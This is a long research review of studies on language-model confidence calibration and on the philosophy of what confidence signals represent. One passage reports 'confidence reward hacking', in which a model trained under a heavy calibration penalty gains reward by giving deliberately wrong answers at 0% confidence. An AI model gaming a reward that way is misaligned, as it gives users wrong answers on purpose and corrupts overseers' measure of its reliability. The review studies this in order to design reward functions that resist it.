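*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives part of the missing explanation for repeated sampling. The method is to sample many answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", and treat the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models are well calibrated by this measure on a range of question-answering tasks, although nobody trained them to be.

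The paper explains this as a by-product of predicting text. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.8 on questions where that answer matches the text only 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.78, and would drop to 0.67 if it gave 0.6 instead. Training should lead the model to make this improvement if it can easily predict, before it starts to answer, how its answers will be distributed over meanings. The theory implies that calibration should fail when the model can't predict this, or when developers train it for something other than predicting text. The experiments support both implications, since calibration broke down when models reasoned step by step before answering, and also after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning.

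A model can be calibrated without having an internal state that is about its own answers. In a quiz with an answer key, the text after a question is normally the correct answer, so a model that predicts the text well also gives good estimates of which answer is correct. On a forum full of careless posts about Australia, the same mechanism would calibrate the model to what people write, whether or not it is true.

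### When a model computes its stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* compares two hypotheses about stated confidence. The *just-in-time* hypothesis is that a model evaluates its answer only when prompted for a rating. The *cached retrieval* hypothesis is that it evaluates every answer automatically, stores the result and retrieves it when prompted for a rating. The main experiments tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. Because the network's state at each position depends only on the text up to that point, its state at the line break can't reflect the request for a rating.

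Pushing the state at the line break towards high or low confidence raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, it should have had no effect. The same intervention at the final colon worked best in later layers, 30 to 35. It had no effect one token after the line break.

The researchers also took the line-break state from a question the model was unsure about and transplanted it into one the model had answered confidently. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. A transplant from another question the model had answered confidently didn't have this effect, so the state carries information about confidence and not just about the content of an answer.

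To trace how confidence information reaches the rating, the researchers blocked the flow of information between positions in the text. With a short prompt, blocking the flow from the question and answer to the final colon changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition. Blocking the flow from the line break to the colon changed about 21%. The model therefore seems to retrieve its confidence rather than compute it on request, although the modest effects suggest other routes too. The line break played a similar role on mathematics problems and exam questions, in the smaller model Qwen 2.5 7B, and in most of the tests on Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers.

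The stored state contains more information than the token probabilities do. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The paper interprets the difference as evidence of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But the additional information may not be about correctness, since the average log probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

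### Answer, rate, then commit or abstain

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that the additional information is about what the model will do. In the experiments, a model answers a question. In a separate step, it sees the question and its answer again and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, using either ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or a number from 0 to 100. It learns only after this rating that it can show the answer to a user or abstain, in which case the user sees "I don't know".

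Kumaran compared these ratings with the probability that the model gave to its chosen option in a multiple-choice question (the *option probability*). He first rescaled the option probabilities by temperature to match the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions. This took temperatures between 3.4 and 7.8, so at the training temperature the probabilities were much too extreme as estimates of correctness.

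Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered without reasoning first. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions given here with four options each, and MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options. The option probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80. The AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.65 for the ratings in words and 0.50 to 0.68 for the numerical ratings. But the ratings were better than the option probability at predicting whether the model would abstain. The table gives the AUROCs for SimpleQA.

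| Model | Rating in words: correctness | Rating in words: abstention | Option probability: correctness | Option probability: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Kumaran's main measure is the AUROC for abstention minus the AUROC for correctness. Across both sets of questions, the median gap was 0.13 for the ratings in words and 0.02 for the option probability, although the option probability had sizeable gaps for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA. He then tested four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 with reasoning on) on these questions and two harder sets. The ratings had a positive gap in 15 of the 16 pairings of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. The option probability is a poorer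 standard of comparison for these models, because a model that has reasoned its way to an answer often gives one token a probability close to 1.

A signal that predicts abstention better than it predicts correctness may still be about correctness, as Kumaran recognises. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, and withholds the second half. Its confidence predicts its abstentions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because 40% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones have the lower figure. The gap of 0.30 is well above the medians he found for the ratings, even though this signal is a calibrated estimate of correctness.

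Kumaran therefore removed from each model's ratings whatever the option probability could predict. If the ratings were just noisy reports of the evidence for an answer, he argues, the remainder would predict nothing. For the ratings in words, the remainder predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). When he instead removed from the option probability whatever the ratings could predict, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). He concludes that stated confidence includes a component aligned with commitment and independent of truth.

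However, a model that misjudges its answers could produce the same result. Suppose two answers each have an option probability of 0.70 and are equally likely to be right. The model rates one at 0.90 and the other at 0.50 and, acting on these ratings, shows the first and withholds the second. The remainders of +0.20 and −0.20 predict its decisions but not correctness, because they are the model's errors. Kumaran's analysis excludes noise that arises only when the model states its confidence, but not errors in an estimate that the model both states and acts on. The signal could therefore be a poor estimate of correctness or a good measure of readiness. Kumaran's own claim is fairly modest, since he accepts that a subjective estimate of correctness can be badly calibrated and still be a form of confidence.

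The activations raise the same problem. Probes on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer predicted whether the model would later withhold it with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen any mention of abstaining. They predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66, and the directions for withholding and correctness were almost perpendicular. Along the withholding direction, the answers formed two clusters. The smaller one contained 15.7% of them, close to the 15.3% that the model went on to withhold. The direction therefore seems to encode a yes-or-no judgment more than a degree of confidence, but the judgment could be either that the answer should be withdrawn or that it is wrong.

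Kumaran also tested whether the activations that go with stated confidence can affect the model's decision to commit or abstain. He computed a direction for stated confidence by subtracting Gemma 4's average activations after low-confidence answers from those after high-confidence ones. He removed the part that overlapped with a similar direction for the option probability, then pushed the activations along the remaining direction while the model decided whether to commit. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while pushing towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. Pushing along the direction specific to the option probability also changed how often it abstained.

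Kumaran ran this test on 200 questions. He used only Gemma 4 because the two directions were too similar to separate in Gemma 3. He applied the push at the moment of decision, so the test shows that the decision is sensitive to this direction, but not that the state after the answer caused the decisions the model makes without a push.

### Components that raise stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that make stated confidence too high. In transcripts where two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, had answered questions wrongly, they replaced the wrong answers with the correct ones. They measured how much this changed each model's preference for high over low confidence figures. Sometimes the preference rose, sometimes it hardly changed, and sometimes it fell sharply, as if the model were more confident in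 its own wrong answer than in the correct one.

They used the last group to find the components that contributed most. These were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same for three sets of questions. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high figures. In further tests, the mechanism responded to the answer in the transcript, largely regardless of whether it was correct.

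Shifting the activations of ten components away from overconfidence reduced expected calibration error on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.49 to 0.11 in the Qwen model and from 0.57 to 0.06 in the Llama model. Replacing those activations with a fixed average lowered the Llama model's error further, to 0.02, but produced a worse Brier score than the shift did (0.161 against 0.146). By Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, this suggests that the replacement also removed some of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

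If stated confidence is an estimate of correctness, these components make it inaccurate by inflating it. If it is a readiness to commit, they make the model readier to stand by its answers, which may be unwise but isn't inaccurate. The calibration results don't settle which it is, because lowering figures that are too high will bring them closer to how often the answers are correct, whatever the figures represent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have strengthened the bias, but they did not compare their models with untuned versions.

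### Descriptions, instructions and signals that are both

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists might be identical. But if both include butter and the man has put margarine in his basket, the detective's list is wrong. The shopping list isn't wrong, because the mistake is in what the man did. A *descriptive* signal, like the detective's list, is supposed to match the facts and is false if it doesn't. A *directive* signal, like the shopping list, specifies what someone or something is supposed to bring about, so it can be obeyed or disobeyed but can't be false.

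If readiness to commit is a purely directive signal, it is an instruction to later parts of the network to output the answer. Once the model has given "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the instruction has been carried out, and no fact about Australia can make the signal false. Overconfidence would then consist of bad instructions rather than false estimates.

The signal might instead predict that the model will commit to an answer, in which case it would be false if the model abstained. Kumaran's results count against this reading, at least if the prediction is a plain one. He used two versions of the final prompt, a neutral one and a cautious one that warned that some questions had no correct option. GPT-4o abstained on 35% of the SimpleQA questions with the neutral prompt and 72% with the cautious one, although its answers and ratings were the same. A plain prediction made when the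 model answered would therefore have been wrong under one prompt or the other for more than a third of the questions. A graded tendency to commit, which different prompts can combine with different thresholds, fits the results better.

Some signals both describe a situation and direct a response to it. Millikan calls these pushmi-pullyu signals, and one of her examples is a hen's food call to her chicks, which means both "there is food here" and "come and eat". If the chicks come and find nothing, they have obeyed the call, but it was false. A commit signal could work the same way and mean roughly "this answer is correct, so show it".

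Papineau's recipe for content supports this reading, provided that training had the right aim. On this recipe, a signal's content is whatever has to be true for the behaviour it produces to achieve its aim. Here the behaviour is showing the answer. If the aim is to give users correct information, the behaviour succeeds only when the answer is correct. A commit-readiness signal would therefore still have "the answer is correct" as its condition of success, however closely it followed the model's own behaviour.

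Vervet monkeys' alarm calls illustrate why a signal's close link to behaviour doesn't determine its content. Suppose the monkeys look up after 95% of eagle calls, but an eagle is overhead for only 10% of them. The calls then predict looking up far better than they predict eagles, and Kumaran's measure might show a large gap between the two. On Papineau's theory, the calls would still mean *eagle*, because a signal that guides behaviour should be closely linked to that behaviour, whatever the signal is about. In AI systems, such a gap shows that stated confidence is a weak indicator of correctness, which matters a great deal to users. It doesn't show that the confidence signal is about something other than correctness.

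Whether showing an answer succeeds only when the answer is correct depends on what training rewarded. If raters rewarded confident answers that they found plausible, showing an answer succeeded when the answer was plausible, and the signal would represent plausibility. Kumaran raises a related possibility, that current training rewards signals that regulate caution and style without tying them closely to correctness. If training instead gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", showing an answer would still succeed only when the answer was correct. But because abstaining would never be rewarded, training would not favor a signal that sorts good answers from bad. It would favor such a signal if it also penalized wrong answers.

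An experiment could test whether the signal has a descriptive half. An estimate of correctness, unlike an instruction to show an answer, can support opposite decisions. Researchers could ask a model to compile a list of common mistakes by submitting only the answers it considers wrong. If the state after the answer is an estimate of correctness, the model should now submit answers with low readings, and pushing the state lower should make it submit more of them. If the state simply favours submission, pushing it lower should make the model submit fewer, as in the original task. On a functional account, the experiment would also help to establish the signal's content, since a belief differs from an urge largely in being available for different goals.

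### Whether confidence is about the model itself

People often describe confidence as a kind of self-knowledge. A signal is about the system's own states only if it represents another of them, and Shea has argued that one well-studied brain signal does this. When an animal expects a reward V and receives a reward r, some of its dopamine neurons signal the difference, the *reward prediction error*, and its brain then adjusts the expectation:

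δ = r − V, and V becomes V + αδ,

where α sets the speed of learning. If a monkey expects 0.5 units of juice and gets 0.8, δ is 0.3, and with α = 0.1 the expectation rises to 0.53. In a 2014 paper, Shea argued that δ represents something about another representation. Its descriptive content is that the reward differed by a certain amount from the value that the animal's brain represented, and its directive content is to revise that value.

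A deflationary reply is that δ represents only that there was more juice than usual. Peter Carruthers has similarly argued that monkeys could opt out of difficult trials because their beliefs about the stimulus are weak, without having any beliefs about their own uncertainty.

The two readings of δ differ when the expectation is wrong. Suppose a lever always delivers a reward of 0.8, but the monkey has so far learned to expect only 0.5. A reward of 0.8 is usual for this lever, so a signal that meant "more than usual" would be false. Yet the monkey's brain needs a δ of 0.3 to correct its expectation. Shea's reading makes the signal true in this case, which is a good reason to prefer it.

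A parallel case for confidence requires a model that has a fact wrong. Suppose the network's internal record has Sydney as the capital of Australia, but random token sampling produces "Canberra", and the model then states low confidence. That confidence is too low if the signal is about whether the answer is correct, but right if the signal is about whether the answer matches the model's own record, in which case it resembles δ. Which of these the signal is about depends on what the mechanism is for. If training kept the mechanism because it caught mismatches of this kind, then by Neander's rule its specific function would be to compare answers with the record, even if the ultimate benefit was that more answers were true.

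Zhao and colleagues created many cases like this by replacing a model's wrong answer with the true one. In some of them, the preference for high figures fell. We would expect this if the model compares the answer with an internal record, but also if it judges the answer against the world and is mistaken about the world. The equation for δ includes V, but the studies of stated confidence have not identified a record that plays the same role, so the deflationary reading is the simpler one for now. Revising V also has no clear counterpart. When a deployed model's confidence is low, it might withdraw or change its answer, but its weights stay the same.

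*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* describes its results as support for a *second-order* account, on which confidence comes from a separate evaluation of an answer rather than from the process that produced it. "Second-order" here describes where the signal's information comes from, not what the signal is about. A teacher who marks a geography test also evaluates each answer separately, but the marks are about whether the answers are correct, not about the pupil's state of mind. In these experiments the model's answer was part of the prompt, like a pupil's answer on the page, and the state that had produced the answer had no detectable effect on the rating.

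In English, however, "I'm 95% sure" describes the speaker. If the state behind the words evaluates only the answer, a model that says this about Australia's capital speaks truly only if it also has a credence to report. Without that credence, the sentence would be false even if the percentage exactly matched the frequency of correct answers.

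## Calibration as a designed target

A developer can make a model's percentages match how often its predictions are correct without knowing whether the percentages represent anything. Some methods change only the percentage that users see. Others change the network itself, or the scores companies use to compare networks.

### Rescaling the output

*Temperature scaling* is the simplest method. After training, the developer adjusts the temperature T, the number that divides every logit before the softmax. If a question has two possible answers, with logits of 2.2 and 0, the first answer's probability is

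exp(2.2/T) / (exp(2.2/T) + exp(0)),

which is 0.90 at T = 1 and 0.75 at T = 2. If the model's 0.90 answers to a set of test questions were right only 75% of the time, T = 2 corrects them. A real test set contains many levels of confidence, so the developer picks the T with the best overall score. This needn't affect how the model chooses its words, because the software can generate the answer at T = 1 and apply T = 2 only to the confidence figure.

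Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change the network or its preferred answer to each question, because the logits keep their order. When each question has two options, the ranking of questions by confidence also stays the same, so confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

The same constant also applies to every subject. Suppose the answers the model gives with 0.90 confidence are right 75% of the time about rivers and 90% of the time about capitals. Setting T = 2 lowers the 0.90 to 0.75, which is correct for rivers but 15 points too low for capitals. A developer who tested only on rivers wouldn't notice the error on capitals.

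### Teaching a model to state percentages

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the network itself produces different percentages. The developer needs example answers labeled with suitable percentages. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Jon-Paul Cacioli based these percentages on how often the model answered correctly. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli set the target at 5% for questions with no correct answers, 95% for those with ten, and in between for the rest.

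Cacioli's first attempt, which was preregistered, failed. To avoid training the model on false answers, it used only questions where the model's most common answer was correct. That left almost no low targets, and the model learned to say "95%" nearly every time. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.55 to 0.51. When Cacioli put the excluded questions back, the AUROC rose to 0.77, while a control model trained on the same percentages in shuffled order scored 0.50. This second result is exploratory, because Cacioli changed the plan after seeing the first one.

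Even the successful model was not well calibrated. It almost always stated its confidence as either 5% or 95%, probably because it had answered most of the training questions correctly either every time or never. Of the answers it gave with 5% confidence, 22% were correct, and of those it gave with 95% confidence, 77% were correct, which gives a calibration error of about 0.18. The training also reduced the share of correct answers from 57% to 50%.

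### Rewards that include a scoring rule

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one ignores whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from it:

reward = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward is

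p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

An honest report (q = p) therefore earns p² on average. For an answer that is right 80% of the time, reporting 80% earns 0.64, while reporting 100% earns 0.60. Because p² grows with p, the model still scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

Other combinations of accuracy and calibration can reward deliberate mistakes. If the reward were the Brier penalty alone, an honest report would earn −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.16 at p = 0.8. The model could earn 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this *confidence reward hacking* in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They show that even when correct answers earn an extra point, hacking can earn more than honesty if the calibration penalty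 is too heavy. With twice the Brier penalty, an honest answer with p = 0.3 earns −0.12 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake. In their experiments, hackable rewards led to selective hacking on existing sets of questions, while rewards that met their conditions resisted it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the training examples so that the model would meet questions it had little basis for answering. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, analysed its uncertainty and then stated a confidence. For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward based only on whether its answers were correct, and a separate classifier, also a full language model, to judge that copy's answers. They tested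 the models on new questions from six other datasets, on subjects such as trivia, mathematics and science.

| | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, new questions | AUROC, new questions | Accuracy, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 53.3% |
| Correct-or-not reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 53.9% |
| Correct-or-not reward plus classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 53.9% |
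| Reward with Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 56.2% |

On HotpotQA, the penalty almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy only slightly (62.1% against 63.0%). On new questions the error was seven times as large, though still less than half that of the model with the ordinary reward. Training on mathematics gave a similar pattern, with an error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on unfamiliar questions often remains high. On such questions, the model's confidences in incompatible answers also tended to add up to more than 1.

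The written analysis accounts for only part of the improvement. Telling the model to skip it raised the error to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on new questions. Giving the model trained with the ordinary reward the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.39. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

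### Grading that makes guessing costly

Companies also shape models through the tests they use to compare them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that nine of ten well-known benchmarks graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, and stating this rule in the question. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above t.

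At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance scores -0.2.

A model is *behaviorally calibrated* if it answers when its chance of being right is above a stated threshold and abstains when it is below. The model doesn't have to state a percentage or even estimate a probability, as long as its willingness to answer rises and falls with its accuracy.

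*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of this work, tested the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. All four abstained more often when the threshold was higher, but not often enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, each scored below the zero it would have got by never answering.

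They also tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. This lowered Gemini's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a company that looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question included a stated penalty of 1 point for mistakes, the same remedy raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. Grading affects which changes to a network look like improvements, but it affects training only if developers act on the scores or use them as rewards.

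Tan and colleagues prove that penalties for wrong answers and the Brier penalty belong to one family of rewards. Suppose a model states a confidence c, and a grader marks the answer under every threshold t from 0 to 1, counting it as an abstention wherever t is above c. If the grader averages these marks with weight 2(1 − t), a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². These are the rewards Damani and colleagues used. A stated confidence therefore specifies whether the model would answer at each threshold, and the Brier penalty scores all of those decisions at once.

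Other weights give other rewards, and an honest report maximises each of them. Some of these rewards penalise slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others do the reverse. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models tended to err in the direction that was penalised less. The developer's choice of weights thus influences how a model misses the target, although the target is still q = p.

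### What developers say they want

Developers don't want every signal to be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues explain that pre-training already pushes a model towards a weak form of calibration, in which the total probability it gives to the texts it considers likely matches how common those texts are. They reprint an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but not after. They also prove that a model with this kind of calibration must make errors when the facts follow no pattern it could learn. If a model has never seen someone's birthday, and people usually answer such questions with a date, the model will spread its probability across the possible dates and give one that is almost certainly wrong. "I don't know" would be a better reply, but a model that always gave it would no longer match its training text. In the 2026 version,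 they conclude that models trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no notion of truth beyond the training documents. The theory counts any statement that the source of those documents can produce as a fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. If the source included careless posts saying that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the theory would count that as a fact.

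For finished products, companies describe a different aim. In *Why language models hallucinate*, an article for general readers, OpenAI criticizes most evaluations for encouraging guessing rather than honesty about uncertainty. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague, and it does leave open how confident a model should be before it answers. Any penalty for mistakes gives the same order, so the ranking is compatible with answering at 1% confidence and with abstaining at 99%. The right penalty depends on the use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. This is why they want the test to state a penalty, even a fairly arbitrary one.

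Some researchers have wanted a model's confidence figure to be more than useful. Keeling and Street quote a 2021 paper in which Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic say that a model should give accurate information and also be honest about itself and its internal state. A confidence figure can meet the first requirement by matching the facts, but it has to match something in the model to meet the second.

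### Whose standard it is

A kitchen thermometer has a column of alcohol and a printed scale. The maker decides where the marks go, and a reading is wrong if it differs from the actual temperature. If the maker had printed every mark two degrees lower, readings that are now right would be wrong, even though the alcohol would behave the same way.

The human body also has temperature sensors, nerve cells whose firing makes us shiver or sweat, but nobody printed a scale on them. If a fault in these cells makes someone shiver on a hot day, the signal has failed by a standard that comes from what the body uses it for. Relabeling the axis on a graph of the firing doesn't change that standard.

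Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by a constant T, so logits of 2.2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.90 at T = 1 and 0.75 at T = 2. On a teleosemantic account, the logits keep whatever content training gave them, because their history is the same. The rescaled 0.75 has a short history of its own, in which the developer compared many values of T and kept the one that scored best. That resembles selection, but each step served somebody's purpose, so any content it supplies is derived from the developer's intentions. On a functional account, the 0.75 has no role in the network, because nothing there responds to it. It may have one in a larger system, such as an app that hides answers with confidence below 0.8 and would therefore show this answer at T = 1 and hide it at T = 2. The standard is clearest on a designer-based account, where the figure is right if 75% of answers given that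 confidence are correct on the questions for which the company built the product.

The case that a system has its own standard is stronger when a reward has trained its confidence reports. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the average reward is p² − (q − p)², where q is the stated confidence and p is the chance that the answer is correct. This is exactly twice the badger's average gain from digging, with q in place of effort and p in place of the frequency of grubs. Training strengthened reports because they matched how often answers of that kind were correct, so a teleosemanticist can say that "80%" represents a frequency of 80%. Because the training covered the whole scale, the problem of the signal that was always too high doesn't arise. If the model says "80%" on a new subject where only 60% of such answers are right, it misrepresents their frequency, like a badger that still digs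 hard after grubs have become scarce.

The developer's choice of reward doesn't by itself make this standard derived as well. A breeder who keeps the best sheepdogs also has a purpose, yet we can still explain the dogs' herding by its effect on sheep. Similarly, the developer's purpose explains why training used a Brier penalty, while the match between reports and results explains why particular dispositions survived training. The lack of a consumer is a more serious problem. A scoring program used the reports during training, but the released product doesn't include it. This is easier to accommodate on Neander's theory, which focuses on the mechanism that produces a signal, than on Papineau's. On Papineau's theory, the best candidates for consumers are the users. They can use the model's reports as one monkey uses another's alarm call, but nothing selected the model and its users to work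 together as the monkeys' calls and responses were.

A functional account of the confidence report depends on how the report is now used. Damani and colleagues had the model answer a question several times, added up the stated confidence behind each answer, and chose the answer with the highest total. Suppose three replies name Sydney with 30% confidence each, and two name Canberra with 80% each. A plain vote chooses Sydney, but the weighted vote chooses Canberra, by 1.6 to 0.9. In their tests, the weighted vote was more accurate than the plain vote. Yet halving every report would leave the winner unchanged, because this use depends only on the ratios between the figures. It therefore gives the system a reason to rank its answers well, but no reason to be calibrated. A system that had to decide for itself whether to risk 3 points on an answer would need the absolute figure.

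On a designer-based account, by contrast, the report must be calibrated because the company wanted it to be, regardless of how anyone now uses it. The public meaning of "80% sure" in English also sets a standard for the report, and that standard largely matches the company's target.

The three accounts differ most about internal signals that nobody trained directly, such as the state that Gemma 3 27B stores after an answer and later uses to report its confidence. No developer set a target for this state, so on a designer-based account it has no standard. A company could build a probe to read the state and then calibrate the probe, but the target would apply to the probe's output. Teleosemantics can give the state a standard because gradient descent adjusts the weights behind internal states that affect the output, including states nobody has thought of. A functional account can base a standard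 on how later layers use the state.

On either account, the state's scale depends on its history or its use, as it did for the badger. So if a researcher plots the state's raw values against frequencies and finds terrible calibration, the researcher may only have assumed the wrong scale.

### Imitating a calibrated speaker

Stephanie Lin and her colleagues warned that a model can become calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. If so, good calibration doesn't show that the model has any confidence of its own to report.

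Imitating a person's calibration is difficult because the person's stated confidence applies to their own answers. Suppose a geographer is right about 90% of the questions on a test and says "90% sure" each time. A model that also says "90% sure" each time but is right about only 60% of them will have a calibration error of 0.30. To be calibrated, the model has to either copy her answers as well, passing on her knowledge along with her confidence, or state how confident she would be in the model's answers. The second option requires information about how reliable the model's answers are.

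That information can come from outside the model. In a hypothetical version of the HotpotQA task, a model gets 90% of the questions right when both necessary paragraphs are present, 60% when one is missing and 30% when both are missing. If the three cases are equally common and the model checks which paragraphs it has and states the matching percentage as its confidence, it will be perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of about 0.78. Anyone who read the same prompts and knew the model's accuracy in each case could do equally well. The separate classifier in the real experiment likewise judged written answers without seeing the activations that produced them, and its calibration error on HotpotQA was only 0.07.

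The classifier did less well on new questions, with an AUROC of 0.58 against 0.68 for the model that reported its own confidence. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from access to the states that produced an answer when it judges that answer. They also suggest other explanations, including practice at reasoning about uncertainty and the need to keep adjusting as accuracy improves during training. A more direct test would change the model and keep the questions the same. Researchers could damage a network's knowledge of capitals and then ask it about them again. Its confidence should fall with its accuracy if it tracks the network's own reliability, and stay the same if it depends on how hard the questions look.

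The imitation worry also depends on how developers trained the model. If they rewarded it for sounding like the geographer, a report succeeded in training when it resembled hers, so resemblance is the standard for such a report on a teleosemantic account, and any calibration was a by-product. The reward with a Brier penalty depended on accuracy about the model's own answers, not on resemblance. Cacioli's fine-tuning is in between, since the model copied written percentages, but Cacioli had calculated them from that model's own record.

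A calibrated report is not necessarily honest in Askell and colleagues' sense. Suppose that an internal state leads a model to treat a group of answers as 90% certain, although only 70% are right. Reporting "90%" would be honest but badly calibrated. Training with a Brier penalty favours "70%", which is calibrated but misdescribes the model's internal state. Training might earn the same reward either by correcting that state or by leaving it alone and adding a step that converts 90% to 70% before output, as temperature scaling does from outside the model.

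The difference could appear in what the model does. If a test states a penalty of 3 points for mistakes, a model that is really 70% confident should abstain, and one that is 90% confident should answer. A model that says "70%" and answers anyway may be acting on a confidence it hasn't reported, or it may be bad at applying the rule. Researchers could check by changing the internal state directly. If the report and the decision to answer both shift by matching amounts, that would be good evidence that the model reports the confidence it acts on.

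To train a model for this kind of honesty, developers would need an independent measurement of its confidence to compare with the confidence it reports. An answer key can't provide that measurement, because it shows only whether "Sydney" is correct and, over many questions, how often answers given at "95% sure" are correct. Developers also couldn't validate the measurement by checking its calibration, because the model's confidence might itself be badly calibrated.

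## From a standard of correctness to a norm that binds

If a confidence signal means 90% but only 70% of the answers given at that level are right, the signal is incorrect. Philosophers disagree about whether failing a standard of correctness implies that someone or something ought to have done better.

### Whether "correct" implies "ought"

The debate is mostly about belief. Nearly everyone in it accepts that a belief that p is correct if and only if p is true. The disputed claim is a prescription:

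one ought to believe that p only if p is true.

Ralph Wedgwood thinks that "correct" is already a normative word. On his view, calling a belief incorrect means that the believer has made a mistake, and other requirements on belief, such as following the evidence, derive from the requirement to get things right. Nishi Shah and David Velleman argue from how people deliberate. Someone who asks herself whether to believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia immediately finds herself asking whether Sydney *is* the capital, not whether the belief would be pleasant. Shah and Velleman explain this by saying that truth is the standard for belief as part of the concept, so anyone who asks what to *believe* has already accepted that standard for her answer.

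Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss reply that "correct" may simply mean "true". The principle would then classify beliefs as true or false without implying anything about what anyone ought to do. Anandi Hattiangadi similarly distinguishes meeting a standard from doing what one ought. A sheet of paper measuring 210 by 297 millimetres meets the standard for A4, but someone who cuts a shorter sheet has done nothing wrong unless she had a reason to make A4.

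Glüer and Wikforss add that the prescription couldn't guide anyone. To follow the advice "believe that Sydney is the capital only if it is", a person must first decide whether Sydney is the capital, and by then she already has a belief about it. Krister Bykvist and Hattiangadi identify another problem, which affects the stronger prescription to believe whatever is true. "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining" can be true, but it becomes false as soon as anyone believes it. The weaker "only if" version avoids this problem, but it never requires anyone to believe anything.

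The objection about guidance isn't decisive. "Buy shares only if they will rise" is useless as advice, yet it explains why investors ought to read company accounts. A norm of truth could explain the rules of evidence in the same way, as Wedgwood thinks. But this defence works only for someone who can follow those rules. Shah and Velleman's argument also assumes a thinker who asks herself what to believe, so even if it succeeds for people, it doesn't automatically apply to a number that a network computes after every answer.

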